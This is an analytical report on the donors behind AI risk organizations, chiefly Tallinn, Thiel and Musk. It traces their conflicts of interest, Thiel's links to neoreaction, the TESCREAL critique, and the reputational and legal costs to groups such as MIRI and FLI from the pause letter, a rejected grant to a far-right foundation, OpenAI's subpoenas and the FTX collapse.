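For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million. The self-enhancement round covers technologies that might help people keep pace with AI, including ways to increase human intelligence. This round brings Tallinn's funding closer to the transhumanism of the early Singularity Institute, while other parts of the programme move away from it.

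### His stakes in AI companies

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build the technology his grantees worry about. He sat on DeepMind's board, led an early investment round in Anthropic and became an observer on its board, according to a copy of his Wikipedia article in the Longterm Wiki. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had doubted the Singularity Institute's whole framework on the 2011 call.

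The objection is that Tallinn profits when these companies grow, so he has a financial reason to prefer research that helps them over campaigns to stop them. Grantees may also hesitate to criticize a company that he partly owns. He also helped finance a safety research fund of more than $10 million alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those four companies founded the forum, an industry body.

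An earlier gift raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Between 2018 and 2020, Tallinn gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company in which his investment firm held a stake of just under 9 percent. The money paid for safety research, but it could also have made his shares more valuable. Tallinn told Kahn that making current systems more transparent might also make it safer to deploy systems smarter than people.

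He had given a broader justification in 2011, when he told Karnofsky that the world needed more safety-conscious groups, "be they commercial or not". If careful companies make a disaster less likely, he might invest in them for the same reason he donated to MIRI, but even a sincere investor can be too generous in judging a company he has invested in.

SFF's grants offer some evidence against the objection. In 2025 it recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. It also recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI. A donor trying to protect his shares probably wouldn't have funded all three. Still, outsiders can't see which projects critical of AI companies people decided not to propose.

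### Founding compared with writing cheques

Tallinn's donations to MIRI provide little evidence that he steered its research. He wanted tools such as tripwires, but MIRI concentrated on logic, and he kept giving. He may have been content with that choice, but that would mean he accepted the staff's research agenda, not that he controlled it.

His work as a founder probably had more effect. The strongest case is FLI, because none of the other three organizations had a large grant program for outside researchers. Tallinn could affect the program without dictating its priorities, because he had helped create FLI and paid to bring together the people who wrote them. His four co-founders might have found another sponsor, although perhaps not as quickly.

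The evidence is weaker for the Cambridge centre. Oxford already had a similar institute without Tallinn as a founder, so the centre's choice of subject doesn't show much about his influence. He did help bring in a second university that took the subject seriously, along with new academics to speak for it.

A founder also loses influence as an organization hires staff and finds other donors. The S-process gives Tallinn more lasting power, because he can choose new recommenders and change their budgets every year. He has probably had more influence on AI risk organizations than Thiel, who mostly supported one of them, or Musk, whose main gift followed a conference that Tallinn had paid for. Musk probably had a larger effect on AI itself, also mainly by founding an organization, OpenAI.

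## How did Thiel's politics become attached to AI risk groups?

Thiel gave AI risk organizations far less than Tallinn did, and his foundation had effectively stopped funding them by the end of 2014, but critics of these groups seem to bring up Thiel's politics much more often than Tallinn's. This is partly because Thiel funded the Singularity Institute, life extension and seasteading at the same time, and journalists often treated his projects as parts of one programme.

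Caulfield and Perlroth (2011) described Thiel in Forbes as paying for ideas he thought would save the world. He blamed nearly every large problem, from the financial crisis to wars over resources, on a slowdown in technological innovation. If he was right, the projects belonged together, since each was a bet on a technology that most investors ignored.

George Packer profiled Thiel for the New Yorker the same year. In a passage quoted in The Baffler's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, Packer wrote that Thiel wanted to live forever, be able to escape to space or an ocean city, and play chess against a robot that could discuss Tolkien. The AI in that passage is a companion, while the institute was warning that AI might kill everyone.

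Thiel's critics also grouped the projects together. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Transhumanist Fantasylands* asked who was financing the "libertarian transhumanists" and named Thiel as a generous funder of both seasteading and groups working toward immortality. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups in the United States, made the same pairing in *PayPal Founder Peter Thiel Continues to Tout Anti-Government Manifesto*, joking that he had invested in "avoiding both death and taxes".

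### What Thiel had written

By then Thiel had published *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. In it he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," which critics have quoted ever since.

Thiel argued that libertarians had lost the political argument and would keep losing it. He considered the 1920s the last decade in which an American could be optimistic about politics. Since then, he wrote, the number of people on welfare had grown and women had gained the vote, and libertarians found both groups hard to win over. He concluded that libertarians should stop trying to win and instead look for places beyond the reach of politics.

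He suggested three such places. The internet already existed, but an escape into it might be imaginary. Space was limitless, but he didn't expect people to live freely there before the second half of the century. Seasteading was less certain than the internet but much more realistic than space, so he supported it. After readers objected to the remark about women, he added in a note that no class of people should lose the vote, although he had little hope that voting would make things better.

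The essay doesn't mention AI or the Singularity Institute, which Thiel had been supporting for more than three years. He rejects "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual" in it, so life extension was part of his political creed, while AI safety apparently wasn't. But he also wrote that the world was in a race between politics and technology, and that its fate might depend on one person's effort. The institute also thought that a few people with the right technology might decide the future. Someone who read both Thiel and the institute could easily have thought they belonged to the same movement.

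### The neoreaction allegation

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement of bloggers, many of them former libertarians, who favour monarchy or something like it. It started with a blog that Curtis Yarvin, a software developer, began in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He proposed turning countries into corporations, with the king as chief executive and the aristocrats as shareholders. These countries would be small and compete for residents, who could leave if they disliked the government but couldn't vote it out. Neoreactionaries also tend to believe that intelligence is mostly genetic and differs between races. They call this belief "human biodiversity", and an older name for it is scientific racism.

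In November 2013 Klint Finley wrote about the movement for TechCrunch, a technology news site. He mentioned that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong. He noted that the co-founder of Yarvin's company had received one of the first Thiel Fellowships, and that the neoreactionary blogger Michael Anissimov had been media director of the Thiel-backed institute by then called MIRI. Finley added that he wasn't alleging a conspiracy and didn't necessarily think Thiel was a neoreactionary, but other people still repeated the connections.

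Thiel invested in Yarvin's company, Tlon, as The Baffler reported in 2014. In 2011 he had given its other founder, John Burnham, then 18, $100,000 to skip college. The evidence that Thiel agreed with Yarvin's politics is weaker than the evidence of financial ties. The Baffler acknowledged that he had never publicly endorsed neoreaction, and relied on similarities in what the two men wrote. In a 2012 lecture at Stanford, for example, Thiel said that a startup is structured like a monarchy because that works better for startups, but he didn't say the same of countries.

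Seasteading was closer to neoreaction than the Singularity Institute was. Patri Friedman, who founded the Seasteading Institute with Thiel, put Yarvin's blog on a reading list in 2009. Yarvin was due to speak at that year's seasteading conference, but the organizers cancelled his appearance.

Anissimov is a more awkward case for MIRI because he connects it to the movement directly rather than through a donor. He was its media director and helped organize the Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a LessWrong page by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity. By late 2013 he was arguing that aristocracies were more financially stable than democracies, and he and some friends had started a neoreactionary site called MoreRight. It isn't clear exactly when he left MIRI, but Finley already described the job in the past tense.

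The institute hired Anissimov in the spring of 2004, well over a year before Thiel's first known gift, so Thiel's money wasn't the reason he was hired. Anissimov's later politics also don't show what the institute believed. But he had handled its publicity for years, which gave outsiders some reason to see him as its public voice.

Apart from Anissimov, the main link between MIRI and neoreaction is that Thiel gave money to both MIRI and Yarvin's company, Tlon. Facebook also took Thiel's money, and nobody would call it neoreactionary on that basis. A donation is better evidence of shared beliefs than an investment, since an investor may only want a profit. Thiel donated to MIRI but invested in Tlon, so if anything, his funding suggests that he agreed with MIRI.

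Some later accounts got the order of events wrong. In one, neoreaction grew out of debates on LessWrong, although Yarvin's blog is two years older than the site. In another, Thiel's money helped Yudkowsky found his institute, but that money arrived five years later.

Yarvin posted comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he started LessWrong. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by a critic who wrote a book on the movement, presents Thiel as a patron of both men. The critic accepts that Yudkowsky explicitly repudiates neoreaction, and adds that Yarvin has written a fierce rejection of Yudkowsky.

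### What LessWrong's readers believed

LessWrong's surveys of its readers' politics give some evidence of how many were neoreactionaries. The *2014 Survey Results* cover 1,503 people. Asked to choose among five broad labels, 67 percent picked liberal or social democratic, 25 percent libertarian and 4.5 percent conservative. A second question offered more specific labels, and 805 people chose one of those below.

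| Label | People | Share of the 805 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-libertarian | 192 | 23.9% |
| Libertarian | 164 | 20.4% |
| Social democrat | 162 | 20.1% |
| Socialist | 89 | 11.1% |
| Moderate | 56 | 7.0% |
| Futarchist (policy by betting markets) | 41 | 5.1% |
| Anarchist | 40 | 5.0% |
| Neoreactionary | 29 | 3.6% |
| Conservative | 23 | 2.9% |
| Communist | 9 | 1.1% |

The published figure for neoreactionaries, 1.9 percent, is a share of everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped this question. Excluding those people, neoreactionaries were still a small minority, though they outnumbered those who called themselves conservatives. The figure doesn't measure how often they commented, and 29 people who write constantly can be very noticeable. Former members told Eruditorum Press that a significant part of the community had been vocally neoreactionary.

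When asked about human biodiversity, LessWrong readers gave it an average rating of 2.93 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (great), just below the midpoint. Many readers who would never have called themselves neoreactionaries therefore didn't reject neoreaction's best-known claim about race. On average, readers rated feminism 3.67 and immigration 4.

The best-known rebuttal of neoreaction also came from this community. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong and then for his own blog, Slate Star Codex, published the rebuttal, which ran to about 30,000 words, in 2013. Neoreactionaries praised monarchies for their stability. Alexander replied that Elizabeth I's family had faced six rebellions in two generations, while modern Britain had gone three centuries without a civil war at home. Finley quoted this argument and put the rebuttal first in his list of reading against neoreaction.

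Alexander later regretted writing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he recalled that the movement's supporters and opponents both assumed he must like it because he was willing to discuss it, and that the opponents harassed him. LessWrong encouraged people to judge an idea regardless of its popularity. Outsiders often read a long, patient reply to a monarchist as a sign of sympathy, and they would have done so whoever was funding MIRI.

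People still dispute how much of the association came from critics' persistence. *Reliable Sources the Story of David Gerard* accuses a Wikipedia editor of using Finley's passing remark about LessWrong to link two groups that mostly disliked each other. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the essay understated the real link.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that all these people started from similar politics. *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?* (2018), by the British anti-racism group Hope not Hate, attributes most of the overlap between neoreaction and the technology industry to the libertarianism already common in the industry. That could explain why Thiel and Yarvin sounded alike in places and why both found readers among Yudkowsky's audience, even if nobody converted anyone else.

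### From Trump's convention to the New York Times

Thiel's politics drew national attention in 2016, when he endorsed Donald Trump in a speech at the Republican National Convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump* (Chait, 2016) presented his support for Trump as a practical application of the 2009 essay.

MIRI had no part in any of this, and Thiel's foundation had stopped supporting it before Trump announced his candidacy. But a donor's later actions can change how people see his earlier gifts. In 2010 Thiel was seen as an eccentric libertarian who liked science fiction, but after 2016 people saw the same gifts as money from a Trump backer. MIRI couldn't have refused the money over his support for Trump, which came later, although anyone who had read his 2009 essay knew what he thought of democracy.

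Cade Metz brought several of these connections together in a February 2021 New York Times article about Slate Star Codex and its place in Silicon Valley. He cited the 2013 TechCrunch story and reported that the investor Balaji Srinivasan had responded to it by privately suggesting that neoreactionaries go after vulnerable journalists.

Some of the article's critics agreed with part of it. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) took seriously the claim that powerful people in technology had ties to the far right. But it called the attempt to put Alexander's blog at the centre of that world "wild and tenuous" and complained that Metz had buried the news about Srinivasan.

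In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the article gave enormous space to the idea that rationalism could lead people into extremism and ignored the possibility that it could lead them out. People who discover that respectable sources are wrong about something may start believing conspiracy theories. Aaronson thought rationalism offered them the better habit of examining each question separately instead of adopting a whole new worldview.

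Either route is plausible, and the LessWrong survey can't show which was more common, because it recorded what readers believed in one year instead of following the same readers for several years. The dispute was also mostly about a blog and its readers. Even if Metz was right about them, it wouldn't follow that Thiel's politics had affected MIRI's research, which by 2014 was largely about mathematical logic.

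### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that seven movements, which they call TESCREAL, share an ideology that promises utopia through technology and has roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early, strongly optimistic form of transhumanism, cosmism looks forward to humanity's spread through space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

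Transhumanism is the historical link. The biologist Julian Huxley, who did much to popularize the word, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanism and eugenics both aimed to produce better human beings and tended to value intelligence very highly.

Donors help connect movements that might otherwise look separate. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing their most powerful systems for six months. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* named Musk and Thiel as champions of longtermism and reported critics' claim that this philosophy had roots in eugenics. Torres told the magazine that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as something that would save humanity, and that "billionaires bought into this". Companies then began building it, and the same people became alarmed at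 how fast it was coming.

That sequence fits the donors' history fairly well. Thiel and Musk both supported safety work and then put more money into laboratories that were building AI. A critic could make this point without mentioning eugenics, because it concerns what the warnings led rich people to do.

Calling Thiel a champion of longtermism is harder to justify. He had supported MIRI and spoken at an early effective altruism conference in 2013, but his 2009 essay was about securing freedom for living people who disliked their governments. Two months before the FLI letter, he told the Oxford Union that the people he once funded had become "Luddites".

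Thiel's quarrel with AI risk groups also makes it harder to treat the TESCREAL bundle as a single ideology. On a loose reading, Thiel and Yudkowsky both belong in it, yet they want opposite things from AI policy. Torres could answer that believers in the same prophecy often disagree about how to act on it, as happens in many religions. But then belonging to the bundle doesn't predict what someone will do about AI, which is usually what the public wants to know.

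The claim about eugenics has a similar weakness. Huxley's views on breeding have no bearing on whether people can control a machine more intelligent than they are, and a worry with ugly origins can still be correct. The history matters more if the old assumptions survive. LessWrong readers' lukewarm attitude to human biodiversity suggests that some of those assumptions did survive, at least on that site in 2014. Showing that they affected MIRI's work would take evidence from its papers, hiring or grants, not just the names of its donors.

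### Thiel turns on the safety advocates

In August 2024 Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan that effective altruists seemed to be winning the argument about AI, and he thought the frightening story was more compelling than the hopeful one. By 2025 he was treating such fears as a political danger.

In an interview that June with the columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel discussed who might take over the world. He mentioned a scientist like Dr Strangelove or Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, but said that in our world "it's far more likely to be Greta Thunberg", the climate campaigner. Douthat replied that Thunberg was on a boat in the Mediterranean protesting against Israel (The Nation, 2025). In his lecture that September, Thiel put Yudkowsky in the same category as Thunberg.

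In his 2009 essay, Thiel described a race between politics and technology, which he wanted technology to win. MIRI, which then planned to build a friendly AI with private donations, was on technology's side. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to halt advanced AI, which in Thiel's terms meant helping politics to win. Thiel's opinion of MIRI reversed mostly because MIRI now wanted something his politics had always opposed.

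Thiel's hostility should help MIRI with people who suspected it of serving him, since few of them would expect a donor to denounce a group that serves him. But it may hurt MIRI with people who admire him, some of whom have power. Third Bit (2026), a personal blog, credits Thiel's money with much of JD Vance's rise to the vice presidency. MIRI wants the US government to restrain AI companies, and having an enemy with friends in that government could make this harder to achieve.

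The older association also persists. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) found influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley citing neoreactionary ideas, and noted reports that Yarvin had attended Trump's inaugural gala. Alexander, by contrast, had thought neoreaction had come to nothing. Interest in Yarvin tends to draw attention to Thiel, which can extend to everything else he funded.

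It is hard, though, to find critics in 2025 or 2026 who hold Thiel's early gifts against MIRI. Third Bit calls him the clearest example of TESCREAL politics, citing his support for Yarvin, Vance and the lawsuit that destroyed the media company Gawker, but not his gifts to MIRI. The TESCREAL label now partly replaces those gifts as a link between Thiel and AI safety, because anyone who accepts that both belong to one ideology can connect them without knowing that he gave MIRI money.

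Metz is now writing a book about the rationalists and their influence on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In letters from August 2025, Zack Davis, a rationalist writer, complained that Metz relied too heavily on comparing belief in the singularity to religion, and wanted him to explain why so many technically trained people had found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing. Neither side's main complaint was about Thiel's politics, but Thiel may well appear in the book, because Metz has also been interviewing Michael Vassar, the former Singularity Institute president whose medical company Thiel backed in 2012.

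## What did it cost when donors became controversial?

Thiel's politics led to some unflattering articles about MIRI, but it is hard to point to a grant, an ally or an employee that MIRI lost as a result. FLI's association with Musk caused it more trouble, and his lawsuit against OpenAI caused trouble even for groups that said they had never taken his money.

A controversial donor can hurt an organization in four ways. Journalists may write hostile stories about it, and people who share its aims may refuse to work with it. It may have to spend staff time and legal fees defending itself. It may also lose money because the donor's funds disappear or other donors stay away. Hostile stories are the easiest of these harms to find because they are published, while a researcher who decides not to sign a letter usually leaves no record of the decision.

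### How "Musk-backed" was the pause letter?

In an open letter in March 2023, FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. It also asked them to agree on shared safety rules during the pause and let independent experts audit them. The signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, who had won an FLI grant in 2015.

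Headlines about the letter emphasized Musk. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), a news report on a think tank's website, named only him in its headline and gave the number of other signatories. Two days later, Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, about four researchers who objected after the letter cited their work.

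Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She thought the letter treated questionable ideas as settled and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters, while AI was already harming other people. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, her co-authors on a well-known paper about language models, criticized the letter on Twitter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected that AI could already make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous by influencing people's decisions, without reaching human-level intelligence.

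Only Dori-Hacohen is quoted as complaining about Musk personally. The letter warned that AI could flood the internet with propaganda, and she found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed it, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought the company. Twitter's plan to charge for research data was also holding back her laboratory. She is probably the closest example of a lost ally here, because she already took existential risks seriously. But she also disagreed with the letter's emphasis, so she might have objected even without Musk's involvement. Gebru was already a critic of the whole movement. The letter also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and he defended the letter.

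Reporters gave different accounts of how much FLI depended on Musk. An article in Carrier Management (2023) called his foundation FLI's biggest contributor. In *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported that FLI got its money primarily from the Musk Foundation, along with the charity Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. They relied on the European Union's transparency register, where organizations that lobby EU institutions describe their own funding. Reuters later corrected its story about the four researchers, changing the Musk Foundation from FLI's "primary" donor to a "major" one.

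VICE World News reported in January 2023 that Musk had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in 2015 and another $4 million in 2021, and that Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder, had given $25 million in 2021. On those figures, Musk had provided 36 percent of the two men's donations. A year after the letter, Bordelon's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024) revealed that Buterin had given far more. Using the figure in that title, Musk's share falls to about 2 percent, and counting other donors would lower it further. InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups, lists FLI's total income for 2023 as only $624,714 in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI therefore can't have received much from Musk or anyone else in the year of the letter.

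"Musk-backed" was a fair description of FLI in its early years, but it no longer described the organization's finances well by 2023. Reporters could hardly have known this, since nobody had reported the full size of Buterin's gift and FLI's own entry in the register pointed to Musk. FLI could have made Musk look less important by publicizing the larger gift, but people would then have asked about its dependence on Buterin.

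Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. This account comes from FLI itself, but it named two prominent researchers who could have contradicted it.

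Some critics suspected that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor, which Tegmark called "quite hilarious". The suspicion had some basis. Semafor reported that Musk had proposed running OpenAI himself in 2018 and walked away after the other founders refused. The letter used OpenAI's newest model as its threshold, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so a pause would have given his company six months to catch up. In response to a similar worry about other countries, FLI said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It's also possible that Musk signed the letter for selfish reasons but other people wrote it for unselfish ones.

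Some of the letter's opponents also had donors with a stake in the outcome. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group whose backers included Google, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. Google was then racing OpenAI, so a pause would have directly affected its business. Neither Google's support for the group nor Musk's donations make the arguments they helped fund wrong.

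The attention also created work for FLI's staff. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added false signatures. Anthony Aguirre, who spoke for FLI, said the organization had verified the most prominent signatories but didn't have the capacity to check the whole list.

### The grant to a far-right foundation

Two months before the letter, FLI faced a scandal over its own funding promise. On 13 January 2023 the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo revealed that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right website. The site had published Holocaust revisionism, and one of its editors had urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

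| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2022 | The foundation holds its first meeting |
| August 2022 | FLI sends a letter of intent, signed by Tegmark |
| Early September 2022 | The site's editor tells Swedish officials that an American foundation has approved $100,000 |
| 20 October 2022 | Officials register the foundation, which was FLI's condition for paying |
| November 2022 | FLI rejects the proposal, by its own account |
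| 15 December 2022 | Expo sends FLI its first questions |
| 13 January 2023 | Expo publishes its report |
| 18 January 2023 | FLI publishes a full explanation |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never paid the proposed grant to Nya Dagbladet. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) explained that FLI had taken the site for a right-of-centre, anti-establishment newspaper. FLI, which campaigns against nuclear war, had liked the site's opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. Later checks found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI said it then rejected the proposal in November, at the fifth of seven steps in its grant process and about a month before any journalist called. Outsiders have to take FLI's word for that date, which matters because it determines whether FLI or Expo caught the mistake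 first.

Tegmark's early answers made things worse. He told Expo that FLI had not approved grants to anyone in Scandinavia. Expo then showed him the letter he had signed promising $100,000, and he stopped replying. His denial was defensible under FLI's process, because FLI had never offered a formal contract. But readers who saw the denial beside the letter had good reason to distrust him. Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote, which explains part of his silence.

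Expo also found that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet. FLI answered that the site had never paid him and that the proposal included no money for him. This addresses whether he gained financially, but not how FLI learned of the proposal or whether the family connection made anyone less suspicious of the site.

Musk had nothing to do with the grant, but the headline quoted in *Elon Musk-funded nonprofit run by MIT professor* started with his name. Tegmark called this "unfair and misleading" in a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said Musk was one of many prominent supporters and had no say in FLI's grants. He also told VICE World News that none of Musk's donations would have gone to the Swedish foundation.

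Tegmark had a point about the headline, because it suggested that Musk's money was going to neo-Nazis. FLI would have had a scandal even without Musk, but his name probably made it bigger by drawing readers outside Sweden who had never heard of FLI or Nya Dagbladet.

In the same statement, Tegmark wrote that FLI made "no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum, and pointed out that the Swedish state had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. Three days after the story appeared, he added a paragraph calling neo-Nazi groups despicable. FLI was much more apologetic in its full explanation two days later. It said it deeply regretted that it might have damaged its community's confidence, and promised to investigate unfamiliar applicants earlier in the process.

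FLI also hired the law firm Dentons, which answered Expo just before Christmas, while FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave and its secretary was travelling. This was a burden for an organization with a few dozen employees. But any loss of allies was hard to see in March, when Bengio, Russell and more than a thousand others signed the pause letter.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit purpose he had funded. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on nonprofits that had criticized it, looking for evidence that Musk was also behind the public campaign against its restructuring. By January 2026 Musk's lawyers were asking for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*.

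NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names FLI, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The recipients were a mixed group; the San Francisco Foundation, for example, said it had criticized OpenAI because it cared about philanthropy and OpenAI had built up its enormous assets for a charitable purpose.

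Encode, which works on AI policy, received two subpoenas in early August. One was addressed to the group and the other to Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, as Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reported. OpenAI wanted documents about Musk and about Meta, another competitor. In Calvin's case, no such documents existed, according to reporting relayed by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy Brained, Sues Nonprofits*. (Despite that title, OpenAI hadn't sued the groups.)

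Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and would gladly have told OpenAI so. The group had even written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

The Future of Life Institute couldn't give the same answer, because Musk had given it $14 million. Its current policy, according to its *Finances* page, is to refuse donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. As written, the policy covers companies, so it doesn't rule out a gift from Musk himself or his foundation.

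OpenAI's side of the argument had some merit, since a company facing a claim of this size doesn't have to trust its critics' public statements about their donors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of avoiding the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

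Bank records and perhaps some letters would be enough to answer a question about funding. But Johnston said OpenAI asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, and what the group had told them. The answers would expose the group's sources and political strategy even if Musk had never given it a dollar. This is the best reason to think OpenAI wanted more than donors' names, or at least didn't mind frightening its critics.

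The burden fell on very small organizations. Encode had three people working on policy, and the Midas Project had one employee. Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life" in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. According to Johnston, insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of news of the subpoena. He pointed out that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidating it. Insurers would have had a reason to stay away even if OpenAI's suspicions were baseless, because even a meritless lawsuit is expensive to defend.

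The subpoenas also helped the groups. Current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company's tactics, and people who had never heard of the Midas Project learned that OpenAI considered it worth subpoenaing. The groups may have gained more allies from the subpoenas than they lost.

Refusing Musk's donations wouldn't have protected the Midas Project, which had never received any. Groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring came under suspicion because Musk opposed it too. OpenAI might have found another reason to pursue them, but Musk's lawsuit let it do so in court.

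OpenAI was still expanding its search in April 2026, weeks before the trial, when its lawyers told the talent agency WME to preserve its communications and explain its work for Musk, according to Jones (2026), in *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama*. Musk lost in May because he had missed the filing deadline, so the verdict didn't address whether any nonprofit had worked with him. What each group handed over is unclear, but parties to a lawsuit normally collect their evidence before the trial, so the subpoenas had probably lost most of their purpose by then. Musk promised to appeal, so the underlying dispute continued.

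### When the money disappears

No organization in these cases lost a donation it had already received. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in November 2022 was much worse in that respect. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organizations working on AI, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*.

The total is a little misleading because $500 million of it went to Anthropic, the AI company. The other recipients shared about $30 million, an average of roughly $430,000 each. That $30 million was still more than four times what FLI had awarded in its first round of grants. Cornell University received $1.5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, received $1.25 million.

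Organizations that were waiting for promised money had to find it elsewhere or cut their plans. Those that had already received it could be forced to give it back, since a bankruptcy court can sometimes order recipients to return what an insolvent company paid them. A nonprofit that had spent $800,000 of a $1 million grant on salaries would have to raise $800,000 from other sources if the court demanded the full amount. People at several groups told reporters anonymously that they feared such demands.

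Nobody could make FLI return Musk's $10 million just because he had bought Twitter or quarrelled with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The main difference between a disliked donor and a bankrupt one is that the bankrupt donor's gifts may have to be returned. There was also a moral difference, because much of the money FTX gave away or spent belonged to its customers. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* sensibly advised organizations to vet donors carefully, but nobody could reasonably expect a small nonprofit to discover a fraud that the customers of a $32 billion exchange had missed.

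The scandal also affected organizations only loosely associated with Bankman-Fried. A month after the collapse, Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) examined where Musk's donations had gone. It described effective altruism as a cause Bankman-Fried had promoted, and the work of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a top priority for effective altruists. This made FLI appear close to Bankman-Fried in an article about a different donor. In its *Frequently asked questions*, FLI now says it is not an effective altruist organization.

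Measuring how many people changed their minds about AI safety because of FTX requires surveys of similar people, using the same questions, before and after the collapse. News coverage can't provide that number, and a survey taken only afterwards couldn't distinguish people who had lost their trust from people who never had any. Members of the effective altruism movement and the general public would also need separate surveys, because most people who followed the FTX story may never have connected it with AI.

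### What famous names brought in return

The pause letter got more coverage than most nonprofits get. *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC, Time and the main American television networks. FLI later counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

Musk probably deserves some of the credit for the letter's publicity, since editors put his name in their headlines. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, ChatGPT was only a few months old, and Bengio's signature was newsworthy to anyone who followed AI research. The letter would very likely have received serious attention without Musk, though perhaps less television coverage.

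An experiment could measure how Musk's endorsement affects people's opinions. Researchers would show randomly chosen people the same proposal for regulating AI, with Musk's name on half the copies, and compare the answers. They would need to analyze the results for his admirers and critics separately, since the two groups might move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether FLI gained from his signature. Suppose 60 percent of people support a proposal without his name and 50 percent support it with his name. If the version with his name reaches 10 million people and the other reaches 1 million, the version with his name has 5 million supporters instead of 600,000. It also has 5 million people who don't support it instead of 400,000, and a politician might care more about that group.

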